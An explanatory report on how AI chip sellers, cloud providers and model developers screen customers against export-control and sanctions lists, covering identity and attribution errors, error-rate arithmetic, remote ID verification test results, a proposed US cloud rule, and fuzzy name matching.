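# Identity and attribution errors in screening customers for AI compute and models

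## What customer screening has to decide and how it can be wrong

Customer screening means deciding whether a company may serve a particular customer. In the AI industry, the firms that sell advanced chips, rent out computing power (compute) or give access to models do this screening. Export controls, sanctions and the firms' own terms of service forbid them to serve certain people and organisations, called restricted parties, either at all or without a licence. For example, suppliers need a licence to send controlled items to foreign parties on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. Screening is part of a broader practice that banks developed, called know your customer (KYC). It involves establishing who a customer is, who owns or controls it and what it wants the service for, both before service begins and while it lasts.

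A screener can flag or refuse a customer it was free to serve, which is a false alarm, or clear a restricted party, which is a miss. Large technology companies have made both kinds of error.

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shut out many eligible customers. The US government had ordered it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it disabled both models for everybody, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls. The Americans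 lost access because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign nationals, not because it misidentified any of them. It may have had no nationality check ready because the order was, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

Apple made the opposite mistake. In February 2015 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions, listed a Slovenian software company, SIS d.o.o., as a narcotics trafficker. SIS had been an App Store developer since 2008. Apple checked its developers' names against the new listings that day and found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple's software failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. (The suffix is the Slovenian counterpart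 of "Ltd".) The address in Apple's records matched the published one. Apple kept hosting and selling the apps for more than two years and eventually agreed to pay $466,912 to settle.

### Who screens, and what each can see

A chip seller has a buyer's company name, order, delivery address and whatever the buyer chooses to disclose about its plans. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that nobody can retract a chip after export or control its end use, so the seller has to judge the buyer correctly before shipment. Restricted parties do obtain chips, as Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Even official approval may rest on little information about the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* relays a New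 York Times investigation of two firms with permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Their addresses led to empty offices, the receptionists had not heard of them, and their executives often had links to firms under US sanctions.

A data centre operator houses the machines and knows the tenant that rents them. If the tenant is a cloud company, the operator may know nothing about the tenant's customers.

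Cloud providers are closer to the use. They bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much compute each customer consumes, and they can cut a customer off at any moment, an advantage over chip sales that Egan and Heim stress. Knowing a customer's consumption is not the same as knowing the customer, though. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud providers had no obligation to verify anyone's identity before granting access to advanced AI compute. (Ownership checks have since become compulsory for chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centres under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).)

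Model developers have the most customers and, for most of them, the least paperwork. They hold an account, a payment method, a network address and the text of the requests. They can ask for more. Anthropic, for example, accepts physical government photo ID from most countries, which its contractor Persona processes. But a developer often sells to an intermediary, meaning a reseller, cloud tenant or other customer that passes access on to someone else. When a software company builds a model into its product, the requests arrive under that company's account, and the developer may not be able to see who typed them.

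### The steps of screening

Customer screening has seven steps. Smaller providers may combine several of them, but each involves a different question and can fail in a different way.

| Step | Question | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the applicant | Is the applicant who it claims to be? | Accepting a forged or borrowed identity, or rejecting a genuine one |
| Compare names with lists | Is this the person or organisation on the list? | Taking a namesake for the listed party, or overlooking the listed party under another spelling |
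| Trace ownership | Who ultimately owns or controls the customer? | Treating a restricted party's subsidiary as independent, or an independent firm as a subsidiary |
| Look for a hidden end user | Who will actually use the service? | Clearing a front because its own record is clean, or taking an honest reseller for a front |
| Link accounts | Do several accounts belong to one actor? | Leaving one actor's accounts unconnected, or merging the accounts of strangers |
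| Review alerts | Is this alert correct? | Dismissing a true match, or confirming a false one |
| Decide and correct | Serve, refuse or seek a licence? Was an earlier decision wrong? | Acting late on a true match, or leaving a wrongful refusal in place |

The order matters because later steps use the results of earlier ones. A comparison of names is useless if the applicant gave a false name, and the provider cannot trace a company's owners if it has confused that company with another.

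Providers sometimes rely on something easier to observe instead of verifying customers. Slack, the workplace messaging company, mistakenly blocked users in December 2018 while enforcing US embargoes. Slack's *An apology and an update* attributes the blocks to location information drawn mainly from IP addresses, the network addresses from which people connect. Slack had no information about its users' nationality.

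Comparing names is hard for a different reason. A sanctions screener may have only a name and perhaps a country of residence, and strict compliance rules require it to investigate even vague resemblances. *More than a Technical Problem*, by OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctions targets, contrasts this with merging two customer databases. An analyst merging databases usually has birth dates, ID numbers or affiliations to settle whether two records refer to the same person, a judgement known as entity resolution.

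Apple also made several later errors in its dealings with SIS. The majority owner of SIS, Savo Stjepanovic, was added to the sanctions list on the same day as his company. Apple had his full name on file as an "account administrator", but it screened only the people whom its records called "developers". In April 2015 SIS moved some of its apps to a second company, incorporated days after the sanctions listing. In September it transferred the rest to a third, whose owner took over the SIS account and replaced the bank details with his own. No Apple employee looked at either transfer, and Apple did no further screening. In February 2017, after improving its software, Apple identified SIS as a possible match and suspended payments on the SIS account, but it kept paying the second company for months. The first error, over punctuation and capital letters, lasted so long because Apple had no working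 check at later steps.

Banks have the most settled routine for reviewing alerts. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes how a first-level analyst compares the customer's name and date of birth with the list entry, clears the alert if they plainly differ, and otherwise passes it to a second-level investigator. Model developers review alerts in a more improvised way. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, apparently because of an automated false positive, and the company complained that it could appeal only through an online form, according to Tom's Hardware. That flag concerned the usage policy, not the customer's identity, but Anthropic also sends people banned for signing up from an unsupported location to an appeal form.

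Screening continues after an account opens because a customer's status can change. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, to the Entity List in November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). A seller that had checked the list for Megaspeed's name a month earlier would have correctly found no entry. Any claim that a provider missed a restricted party therefore needs to include a date.

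### Identity errors and attribution errors

An identity error is a mistake about who the customer is. In 2011, a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car on credit because his name was supposedly on a government "terrorist list". The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly matched him to someone with a similar name and put the match in his file. *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reports that the class action that followed covered 8,185 people with such entries. Apple made the opposite identity error when it failed to recognise SIS.

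An attribution error occurs when a provider knows who the customer is but is wrong about whom the customer belongs to or acts for. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies and the foreign entities they control. The Free Press Journal, relaying a Financial Times investigation, reported that the Chinese firm Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. The entity was real and located in Singapore, but the terms covered it because its parent was Chinese. According to the same report, ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they used through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Neither practice reportedly broke US or Chinese law, so these were restricted parties only under Anthropic's own terms.

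Attribution errors can also hurt eligible customers. Suppose a provider refuses a Singapore start-up because its founder was born in China, although no Chinese company owns or directs any part of it. The provider has identified the founder and the firm correctly but is wrong about who controls the firm.

The distinction matters mostly because the remedies differ. Better passport checks would not catch a ByteDance engineer who signs up under his own name, because his passport is genuine and doesn't list his employer. Complete ownership records would not have helped Ramirez. As a rough rule, a provider can reduce identity errors with better documents and better matching of data it already holds, but to reduce attribution errors it needs facts about other parties, such as shareholders, employers and paying clients. One scheme can involve both kinds of error. Anthropic has accused operators linked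 to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using thousands of fake accounts to generate tens of millions of exchanges with Claude. A provider facing such a scheme has to discover that the account holders are not who they claim to be, and then find out who they work for.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Errors can be counted the same way whatever their cause. Every customer is actually either restricted or eligible, and the provider either flags or clears them. The numbers in the table are for an invented provider with one million accounts, 100 of them restricted.

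| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restricted** | 95 (true alerts) | 5 (misses) | 100 |
| **Eligible** | 9,999 (false alarms) | 989,901 (correct clearances) | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The miss rate is the share of restricted parties that the provider clears, which is 5 out of 100, or 5%. The false alarm rate is the share of eligible customers that it flags or refuses, which is 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Both rates use a row total in the table as the denominator, while the share of alerts that are false uses a column total and is 9,999 out of 10,094, or about 99%.

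The miss rate and the false alarm rate have to be judged together, because a provider can reduce either one to zero by ignoring the other. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it switched off both models for everyone. It served no foreign nationals, but its false alarm rate among American users was 100%. Smaller tradeoffs of this kind happen daily. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, note that fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are instead of requiring an exact match, produces more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives.

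A false alarm rate also depends on what is counted and at what stage. Huyut's automated screen raised 5,823 alerts on fewer than 3,000 customers, since one customer can resemble several list entries. It flagged 1,653 eligible customers. A simple rule then cleared anyone whose date of birth conflicted with the list, which left 298 of these customers for the second-level investigators. The false alarm rate could use either 1,653 or 298, depending on the stage at which it is measured. The invented provider above has one alert per flagged customer, counted before review.

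### Why a good screen can produce almost nothing but false alerts

The provider in the table catches 95% of restricted parties and has a false alarm rate of only 1%, yet 99 of every 100 alerts are wrong. The base rate, the share of all applicants who really are restricted, is only 0.01%, so the eligible applicants flagged by mistake far outnumber the restricted parties caught.

A second illustrative provider rents large amounts of compute to 300 customers, 15 of them restricted, and its screening has the same two error rates. It can expect about 14 true alerts (95% of 15) and about 3 false ones (1% of 285), so roughly one alert in six is false. This share is lower than the first provider's because the base rate is 5% rather than 0.01%, not because the screening method is better.

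The general relation is short. Write *m* for the miss rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *p* for the base rate. Then

false alerts per true alert = (*f* / (1 − *m*)) × ((1 − *p*) / *p*).

The first factor depends on the quality of the screen, and the second depends only on who applies. The first is about 0.0105 for both invented providers. The second is 9,999 for the provider with a million accounts, which gives about 105 false alerts per true alert, and 19 for the provider with 300 customers, which gives about 0.2. To make half its alerts true while still catching 95 of the 100, the larger provider would have to flag no more than about one eligible customer in 10,500.

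A high share of false alerts does not prove that sanctions screening is poor, though industry accounts often cite it as proof and commonly put the share above 90%. Suppose the provider with a million accounts replaced its software with random flagging of 1% of accounts. It would catch one restricted party instead of 95, but the share of its alerts that were false would rise only from 99.06% to 99.99%. A worse screen can even have a lower share of false alerts. If the provider flagged only exact matches, it might catch 50 of the 100 restricted parties and flag 50 eligible customers. Only half its alerts would be false, but it would be serving 50 restricted parties instead of five.

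The same caution applies to published tests, because their designers set the base rate. Allen and Hatfield compared 2,756 pairs of names and addresses in a set designed so that half were true matches. Huyut screened 12,200 synthetic customers, about 10% of them listed persons. His fuzzy screen found 93.1% of the listed persons but also flagged about 15% of the eligible customers, so about 60% of the customers it flagged were eligible. At the same two rates, 99.9% of the customers flagged among a million accounts with 100 restricted parties would be eligible. This calculation is only illustrative, because Huyut deliberately filled his eligible group with namesakes and near-namesakes, and an ordinary customer base would set off far fewer false alarms. A test's miss rate and false alarm rate can be applied to a real provider if hard cases are about as common in both, but estimating the share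 of alerts that are false also requires the provider's base rate.

The figure is probably popular because providers can easily obtain it. Reviewers close each alert as true or false, and somebody adds up the results. Calculating the false alarm rate also requires the number of eligible customers, but the total number of customers is usually close enough. The miss rate is much harder to measure because reviewers never see a restricted party that nobody flagged. For example, Apple's records for 2015 and 2016 would have shown no error over SIS.

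## Verifying that the applicant is who they claim to be

Providers first check that the name an applicant gives belongs to that applicant, since all the later steps rely on it. Most customers sign up online, so providers usually check remotely.

A person typically photographs an identity document with a phone and then takes a selfie. Software checks the document for signs of forgery and compares the selfie with the portrait on it. A liveness check is meant to detect whether the camera is pointing at a living person rather than a photograph, screen or mask. A provider may also send a code to the applicant's phone and charge a payment card. A company applying for an account has to supply a registry extract or registration number, often a tax number, and sometimes evidence that the person signing up is authorized to act for it.

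| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | The document looks genuine, so the named person probably exists | Whether the applicant is that person |
| Selfie against document photo | The face in the selfie resembles the portrait | Whether the document is genuine and the selfie live |
| Liveness | A living person was in front of the camera | Who will use the account afterwards |
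| Code sent to a phone | The applicant can read messages sent to that number | Whose number it is |
| Payment card | The card issuer accepted the charge | Who ultimately pays |
| Registry extract | A company with this name and number exists | Whether the applicant has anything to do with it |
| Tax number | The number belongs to the named company | Whether the applicant copied it from an invoice |
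| Proof of authority | The company lets this person sign for it | Who owns the company and for whom it is buying |

An impostor has to beat only the checks that his method would otherwise fail. Someone who forges a document with his own portrait on it will pass the face comparison and the liveness check, so only the document check can stop him. A thief with a real passport will pass the document check but has to get past the other two. Someone who pays a willing passport holder to go through the process passes all three, because the document is real and the person presenting it is its owner. A user in *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, pointed out that anyone can get someone else to verify their ID for an organisation.

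A genuine document shows that a person exists, and a live selfie shows that this person took part in the sign-up, but neither shows that the person will use the account. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each individual can verify only one account or organisation. A buyer of identities therefore needs a new accomplice for every account, which makes the scheme more expensive but does not prevent it. Payment cards have a similar weakness. The ByteDance engineers who reportedly expensed personal Claude subscriptions could have paid with cards in their own names.

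Verifying a company's details does not establish that the applicant represents it. Many business registers are public, so an impostor can copy a real firm's name, address and registration number. OpenAI may compare a submission with official registration or tax records and may ask applicants to show that they are authorised to complete verification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an organisation's representative to provide the firm's legal name, address and registration number, as well as a personal photo ID, but does not list proof that the representative may act for the firm. Unless the provider contacts the firm through details it has found independently, a person with a genuine ID might be able to sign up in the name of a company they have no connection to.

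### How often genuine people fail

The US General Services Administration (GSA) tested complete verification products on people's own phones. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for 3,991 people the agency recruited across the United States and its territories. Each participant photographed an ID and took a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. The researchers counted every rejection of a genuine person as an error, whether it came from a poor image, the document check, the face comparison or the liveness check.

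The best product rejected 10.5% of genuine participants. Three others rejected 14.3%, 14.6% and 15.8%, and the fifth rejected 53.1%.

These rates probably overstate how many people would ultimately be turned away, because participants did not learn whether they had passed and so had no reason to retake a bad photo. On the other hand, the study left out people who gave up partway, who may have been less comfortable with the technology. If the hypothetical provider with a million accounts checked everyone with the best of these products, about 105,000 eligible customers would fail at the first attempt, more than ten times the 9,999 false alarms in the earlier example. Even if four in five of them passed on a second try, about 21,000 would still fail.

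The researchers also compared groups, calling a product inequitable if its rejection rate for any group fell outside a margin around the product's average. They set the margin by repeatedly resampling the participants. One product, with an average rejection rate of 15.8% and a margin of 5.5 points, rejected Black participants and people who reported the darkest skin tones more often than its upper limit. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its lower limit. The other three products had no group outside the margin.

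That last finding is weaker than it sounds. One of the three had an average rejection rate of 14.3% and a margin of 7.9 points, so it could have rejected a group 22% of the time without counting as inequitable. Only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin tones. Fatima and colleagues noted that, besides the one product over the limit, three others came close to it for this group. The study gives good evidence of a disadvantage in one product but cannot rule out smaller disadvantages in the others.

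Better-known tests of face comparison cover less of the process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests vendors' algorithms on existing images, such as visa photographs and mugshots, and reports false matches and false non-matches separately. It does not test how people take the photographs, how software checks the document or whether the selfie is live. Three of the five products in the GSA study used face-comparison algorithms that NIST had tested, yet all five rejected more than 10% of genuine applicants. A provider that chooses a product for its NIST ranking still doesn't know how many customers the whole process will reject.

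### How often impostors pass

The GSA study did not measure false acceptances. The best recent evidence on those comes from the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested face comparison, document checks and liveness checks separately. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

Face comparison did best. The test used 16 systems and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, from the trade publication Biometric Update, reports that ten systems met every threshold and five met every goal, though three rejected more than half of genuine matches. Some systems failed before the comparison, when cropping the portrait out of the ID photograph, and for a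 couple of vendors those failures varied between demographic groups.

On the median system, the false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, and only seven of the 16 systems kept that higher rate at an acceptable level. The higher rate is the relevant one for customer screening, since anyone choosing a passport to borrow would look for an owner who resembles them. The vendor Shufti counted 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of this kind, or 0.02%.

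Liveness checks did worse. Active checks require the user to do something for the camera, while passive ones only analyse the image. Eight of the 12 passive systems rejected few enough genuine users to be acceptable, but only one let through few enough attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Three of the six active systems stopped enough attacks. One of these stopped every attack in the test but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly over the 5% that DHS allowed.

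Document checks were the weakest part. DHS tested seven systems on Maryland and California IDs and on fraudulent documents obtained with help from a Homeland Security Investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four systems rejected too many genuine documents and five accepted too many fraudulent ones. Only one system met the minimum on both measures. The vendor Microblink has published figures for its own entry that fit that system's description.

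| Check | System | Genuine rejected | Fraudulent accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison | Shufti | Below 0.68% | Below 0.01%; 0.02% for similar impostors |
| Liveness, passive | Paravision | Below 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Liveness, active | Idemia | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Document | Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Document | Anonymous system 5 | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Document | Anonymous system 4 | Above 97% | Above 10% |

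The last system accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents but more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so it was over three times as likely to accept a forgery as a real ID. Someone who saw only its false rejection rate might have thought it was strict but secure.

A genuine applicant has to pass every check, so false rejections add up. If errors were independent, a chain of Microblink's document check, Idemia's liveness check and Shufti's face comparison would reject about 8% of genuine applicants, not far below the rate for the best complete product in the GSA study. False acceptance rates do not combine in the same way. Shufti's face comparison is excellent, but it adds nothing against a forger who uses his own portrait, so the provider has only the document check to stop him.

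Allowing retries helps both honest customers and forgers. If a forger submits five different forgeries to system 5 and each has an independent 13.8% chance of passing, at least one will get through about half the time. With Microblink's rate, the figure would be about 4%. A provider with a weak document check must therefore choose between letting honest customers try again and limiting a forger's attempts, whereas one with a good check can allow more retries.

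DHS had tested 12 document systems in an earlier round but withheld the detailed results to avoid helping fraudsters. Biometric Update reported that Arun Vemury, a DHS official, described the error rates only as "quite large". It also reported that DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and that NIST's current guidelines on digital identity include that recommendation. This limit may be adequate for benefit claims, where a forger gains one payment, but it is loose for access to a model or a computing cluster if one successful forgery can serve a whole organisation.

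None of these published rates is specific to documents or faces made with generative AI. The liveness results cover only fakes presented to the camera, so they don't show how well a system detects deepfake video fed directly into the software in place of the camera image. OpenAI and Anthropic require a physical document and refuse scans and screenshots. This makes it harder to submit a generated image directly, but a forger can still print one.

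### What model developers ask for

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 as a condition for using advanced models and some other capabilities on its developer platform, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI now has separate business and identity checks and may require either or both, depending on the product. The identity check requires an original government ID from a supported country or territory and, on request, a selfie. OpenAI does not accept expired cards, temporary paper licences or digital driver's licences. Passing does not guarantee access, since some models and programmes require a separate review. Approval for one product also doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

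Anthropic asks for verification less routinely. It may do so when users try to use certain capabilities, or as part of integrity and compliance checks. It accepts much the same documents as OpenAI.

The companies differ more in what happens after a failure. Anthropic allows several attempts, says that a better photo or a different ID resolves most failures, and offers a form for requesting staff review of the rest. OpenAI allows retries and appeals only in some cases, does not let anyone override a result manually, and gives no further details about individual decisions. However, people who fail keep the access they already had, so a false rejection denies them only the new model or feature. Neither company gives a failure rate on its help page.

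Complaints on OpenAI's forum show some of the ways in which genuine applicants say they have failed:

- A developer in Taiwan submitted a national ID in Chinese while his OpenAI account was in English. He reported an immediate "Identity Mismatch" in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, and the system would not let him try again with his passport, which has his name in English.
- A user posting as ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID, not knowing that this would make the verification fail. His organisation then became ineligible for another attempt.
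- Another user tried a passport, a driving licence and a national ID, and each time got a message that the session had expired, according to *Organization could not be verified*.
- In *Callback from Persona ID check does not reach OpenAI, or get registered*, the problem was a check that succeeded at Persona, the verification contractor, without OpenAI's system recording it. A reply in that thread offered a manual review, which OpenAI's current help page rules out.

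These accounts are unconfirmed and come from people with a reason to complain, and they can't show how common such failures are. But they suggest that some rejections have little to do with doubt about who the person is. The Taiwanese developer needed a second attempt or software that could match a name across two scripts, and better forgery detection would not have helped him.

### The proposed US rule for cloud providers

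The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which the US Commerce Department published on 29 January 2024, proposed making customer verification compulsory for companies that rent out servers. US cloud providers would have had to run a written "customer identification program" and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The department was mainly concerned about hackers who rent American servers and quickly move to new ones, but the proposal also covered foreign customers who train large AI models.

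Providers would have collected every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would have had to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control an account. Each provider could have chosen its own methods, with or without documents, as long as they supported a "reasonable belief" about the person's true identity. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

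Under this design, a provider would have used unverified information to decide whose information to verify. A foreign applicant who supplied an American name and address and connected through an American network might never have reached the identity check. The department evidently recognized this problem, because it asked the public whether the required data would let providers tell foreign customers from others.

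The proposal did deal with false rejections. It would have required each programme to offer redress to legitimate customers who failed verification, and to set out when a customer could keep using an account while the provider made further attempts to verify them. Providers would also have had to report how many foreign accounts they had not verified, and to certify each year that they had tracked every failure and its outcome. The count would have been useful, but it is not an error rate, because it combines honest customers whose photos were blurry with impostors whom the provider caught, and omits impostors whom the provider accepted.

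The rule seems never to have become final. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, listed it as proposed and not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy. There is no sign of a final version since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule, the one on resellers and AI training.

The department's separate remote-access rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule doesn't prescribe how to verify a customer's identity, but it makes verification more important, because a provider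 has to establish which company the customer is before it can look up the parent.

### Privacy and exclusion

Industry groups objected to the 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to users around the world who value the privacy of sensitive information. Others predicted that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the proposal's aim but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that its measures would be ineffective.

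The criticism that identity verification is ineffective is partly right. A well-funded restricted party can pay someone with a genuine passport to apply on its behalf, and document and face checks won't detect this. But verification still makes it more expensive to invent identities in large numbers, and it gives investigators a named person to question later. The value of these benefits depends on how many restricted parties would otherwise use invented identities, which nobody has measured.

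The privacy risk depends largely on what a provider keeps and for how long. In the GSA study, vendors had to delete participants' data within 24 hours. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep verification records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account, although the records needed only to describe the evidence, not include a copy. Anthropic leaves IDs and selfies with Persona and looks at them there when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Quick deletion limits the damage from a data breach but makes a wrongful rejection harder to correct and a forgery harder to find afterwards. A provider could ease both problems by deleting images early and keeping a short record of which document it checked and why the check failed.

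Exclusion is harder to see, because a failure rate based only on completed submissions leaves out people who can't start the process. People without a camera phone or a current physical photo ID never submit anything for the software to reject, and neither do people from unsupported countries. In *Organization Verification Policy*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, users could not work out whether a Russian passport was acceptable for someone living outside Russia.

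Fatima and colleagues argued that we should judge even an error rate above 10% against the alternatives. Checking in person is less convenient, and checking only a name, birth date and social security number is more vulnerable to fraud. They suggested comparing documents with an authoritative source, such as a motor vehicle agency's records, where one is available. That would help against forgeries, but mostly in countries whose agencies offer such a service, so a company with customers worldwide would benefit unevenly.

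Strict verification makes the most sense when an impostor could gain a lot and there are few customers. A provider that rents large clusters to 300 customers can call each company, meet its representative and accept unusual documents after a closer look. A developer with a million accounts cannot do that for everyone, and requiring a passport and a selfie for ordinary use would shut out many eligible people to stop a few impostors. It can instead ask for these only when a customer wants more dangerous capabilities or much more compute, and offer another way to verify anyone whose documents the software cannot read.

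## Comparing customer names with restricted-party lists

After verifying an applicant's name, a provider must check it against lists of restricted parties. Searching only for exact matches misses too many listed parties, because the names of people and companies often have several legitimate spellings and the list may use a different one. Providers therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are, and send high-scoring pairs to a reviewer.

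### From two names to a score

Most screening software starts by normalising the customer's name and the listed name, which means removing differences in capital letters, punctuation, accents and spacing. It may also convert variants of a legal form, such as "Ltd" and "Limited", to a single version.

"SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o.", the names that Apple's tool failed to match, show how much this step can matter. A common measure of similarity is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one string into the other. Dividing that number by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from one gives a similarity score. As written, the two names are six edits apart, which is a score of 40 out of 100. Ignoring capitals raises the score to 70, and removing the full stops makes the names identical. (OFAC did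 not publish how Apple's tool calculated scores, so this is only an illustration.)

If the names are in different scripts, the software next transliterates one of them, usually into Latin letters. It then selects candidate entries, because comparing every customer with every list entry in detail would take too long. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes a typical arrangement, in which a search index first finds a broad set of possible matches and a slower algorithm scores only those. The slower algorithm never scores an entry that the index misses.

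Scoring often combines several measures. Jaro-Winkler similarity depends on how many characters two names share in roughly the same positions and how many of those are out of order, with a bonus for identical opening letters. "Rafiq" and "Rafik" share four letters out of five, all in order, so their basic score is (4/5 + 4/5 + 1)/3, or 0.87. The four identical opening letters raise it to 0.92. Phonetic codes compare sounds instead. Soundex, the oldest in common use, keeps a name's first letter and replaces the consonants after it with digits, using the same digit for similar sounds, so both spellings become R120. In a worked example from Salv, a vendor of screening software, "Shehadeh Rafiq Deha" and "Shehadeh Rafik" get a full-name score of 0.93.

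OFAC's free public search tool works in a similar way. It combines two algorithms, Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*. In January 2021 OFAC added a third algorithm and advised users to repeat any earlier tests, since the results could change. The tool applies this fuzzy logic only to the name field, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021), so a misspelling is much more likely to cause a missed match in a search by address.

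Finally, the provider sets a match threshold, the score above which it treats two records as a possible match. OpenSanctions uses 0.7 by default and suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for users who can tolerate few false positives. Thomson Reuters says in *DPS Search Engine* that most customers of its denied-party search engine choose 80%. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend any threshold and told users to rely on their own risk assessments. A single threshold would not suit every product, because a score of 80 in one does not mean the same as 80 in another. OpenSanctions, for example, advises a threshold of 0.5 for one of its older algorithms, which gives lower scores. A provider that copies a competitor's threshold without testing it on its own software will not know what error rates to expect.

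### Why no threshold gets every name right

The table shows scores for six pairs of names, calculated after normalisation and listed in order of their Jaro-Winkler scores.

| Pair | Edit-distance score | Jaro-Winkler score | Same Soundex code | What the pair is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalid Mehmood / Khalid Mehmood | 100 | 100 | Yes | Two different men |
| Rafiq / Rafik | 80 | 92 | Yes | One Arabic name |
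| Goldstream / Goldstein | 70 | 90 | Yes | Presumably two different companies |
| Crimea / Krimea | 83 | 89 | No | One place |
| Evgenii / Yevgeny | 57 | 81 | No | One Russian name |
| Zhang / Cheung | 50 | 70 | No | One Chinese surname, in Mandarin and Cantonese |

A Jaro-Winkler threshold of 91 would exclude Goldstein but miss three of the four genuine pairs. A threshold of 70 would catch all four, along with Goldstein and many other false matches. Soundex misses Krimea because it always keeps the first letter, and it also gives the two companies the same code. The company names come from Oracle's *Entity Matching Rules*, where they illustrate a rule that deliberately pairs "Goldstream Properties Ltd" with "Goldstein Properties Inc" for someone to check.

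Legal forms in company names cause errors whether the software keeps them or removes them. OpenSanctions notes that the US sanctions list contains a Russian firm as "Limited Liability Company Promlogistika", with the legal form translated instead of transliterated. A customer who signed up as "OOO Promlogistika", using the usual Russian abbreviation, would have an edit-distance score below 40 against that entry. Removing the legal forms would make the two names identical, but removing "d.o.o." from "SIS d.o.o." leaves only three letters, which many unrelated firms might use. OpenSanctions also warns that its own company matching works poorly on misspelt legal forms such as "Lymited".

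Differences in word order are easier to handle. Token sort puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before comparing them, while token set compares the words that the names have in common. Token set also handles a missing middle name, but it gives a perfect score whenever one name contains all the words of the other, so "SIS" would match "SIS Cloud Services" completely once the suffix is removed.

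Romanisation causes both misses and false alarms. The Chinese surname 张 is Zhang in pinyin, the standard mainland system, but often Chang in Taiwan and Cheung in Hong Kong. Chang is also the pinyin spelling of a different surname, 常. Pinyin without tone marks turns 张伟, 张威, 张薇 and 章伟 all into "Zhang Wei", so identical romanised names may belong to different people. Adjusting the match threshold cannot restore the lost information, but asking Chinese customers for their names in characters can, if the list also includes the characters.

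Huyut measured how often a fuzzy screen finds listed people under different kinds of spelling. The screen used a token-set score with a threshold of 85, and he tested it on 200 synthetic customers for each kind of spelling, all based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. He then added a second search that compared names across scripts using embeddings, which are numerical representations of the names produced by a language model.

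| How the listed person's name appears | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as listed | 100% | 100% |
| Under a listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Words reordered or dropped | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Cyrillic name in Turkish romanisation | 90.5% | 96% |
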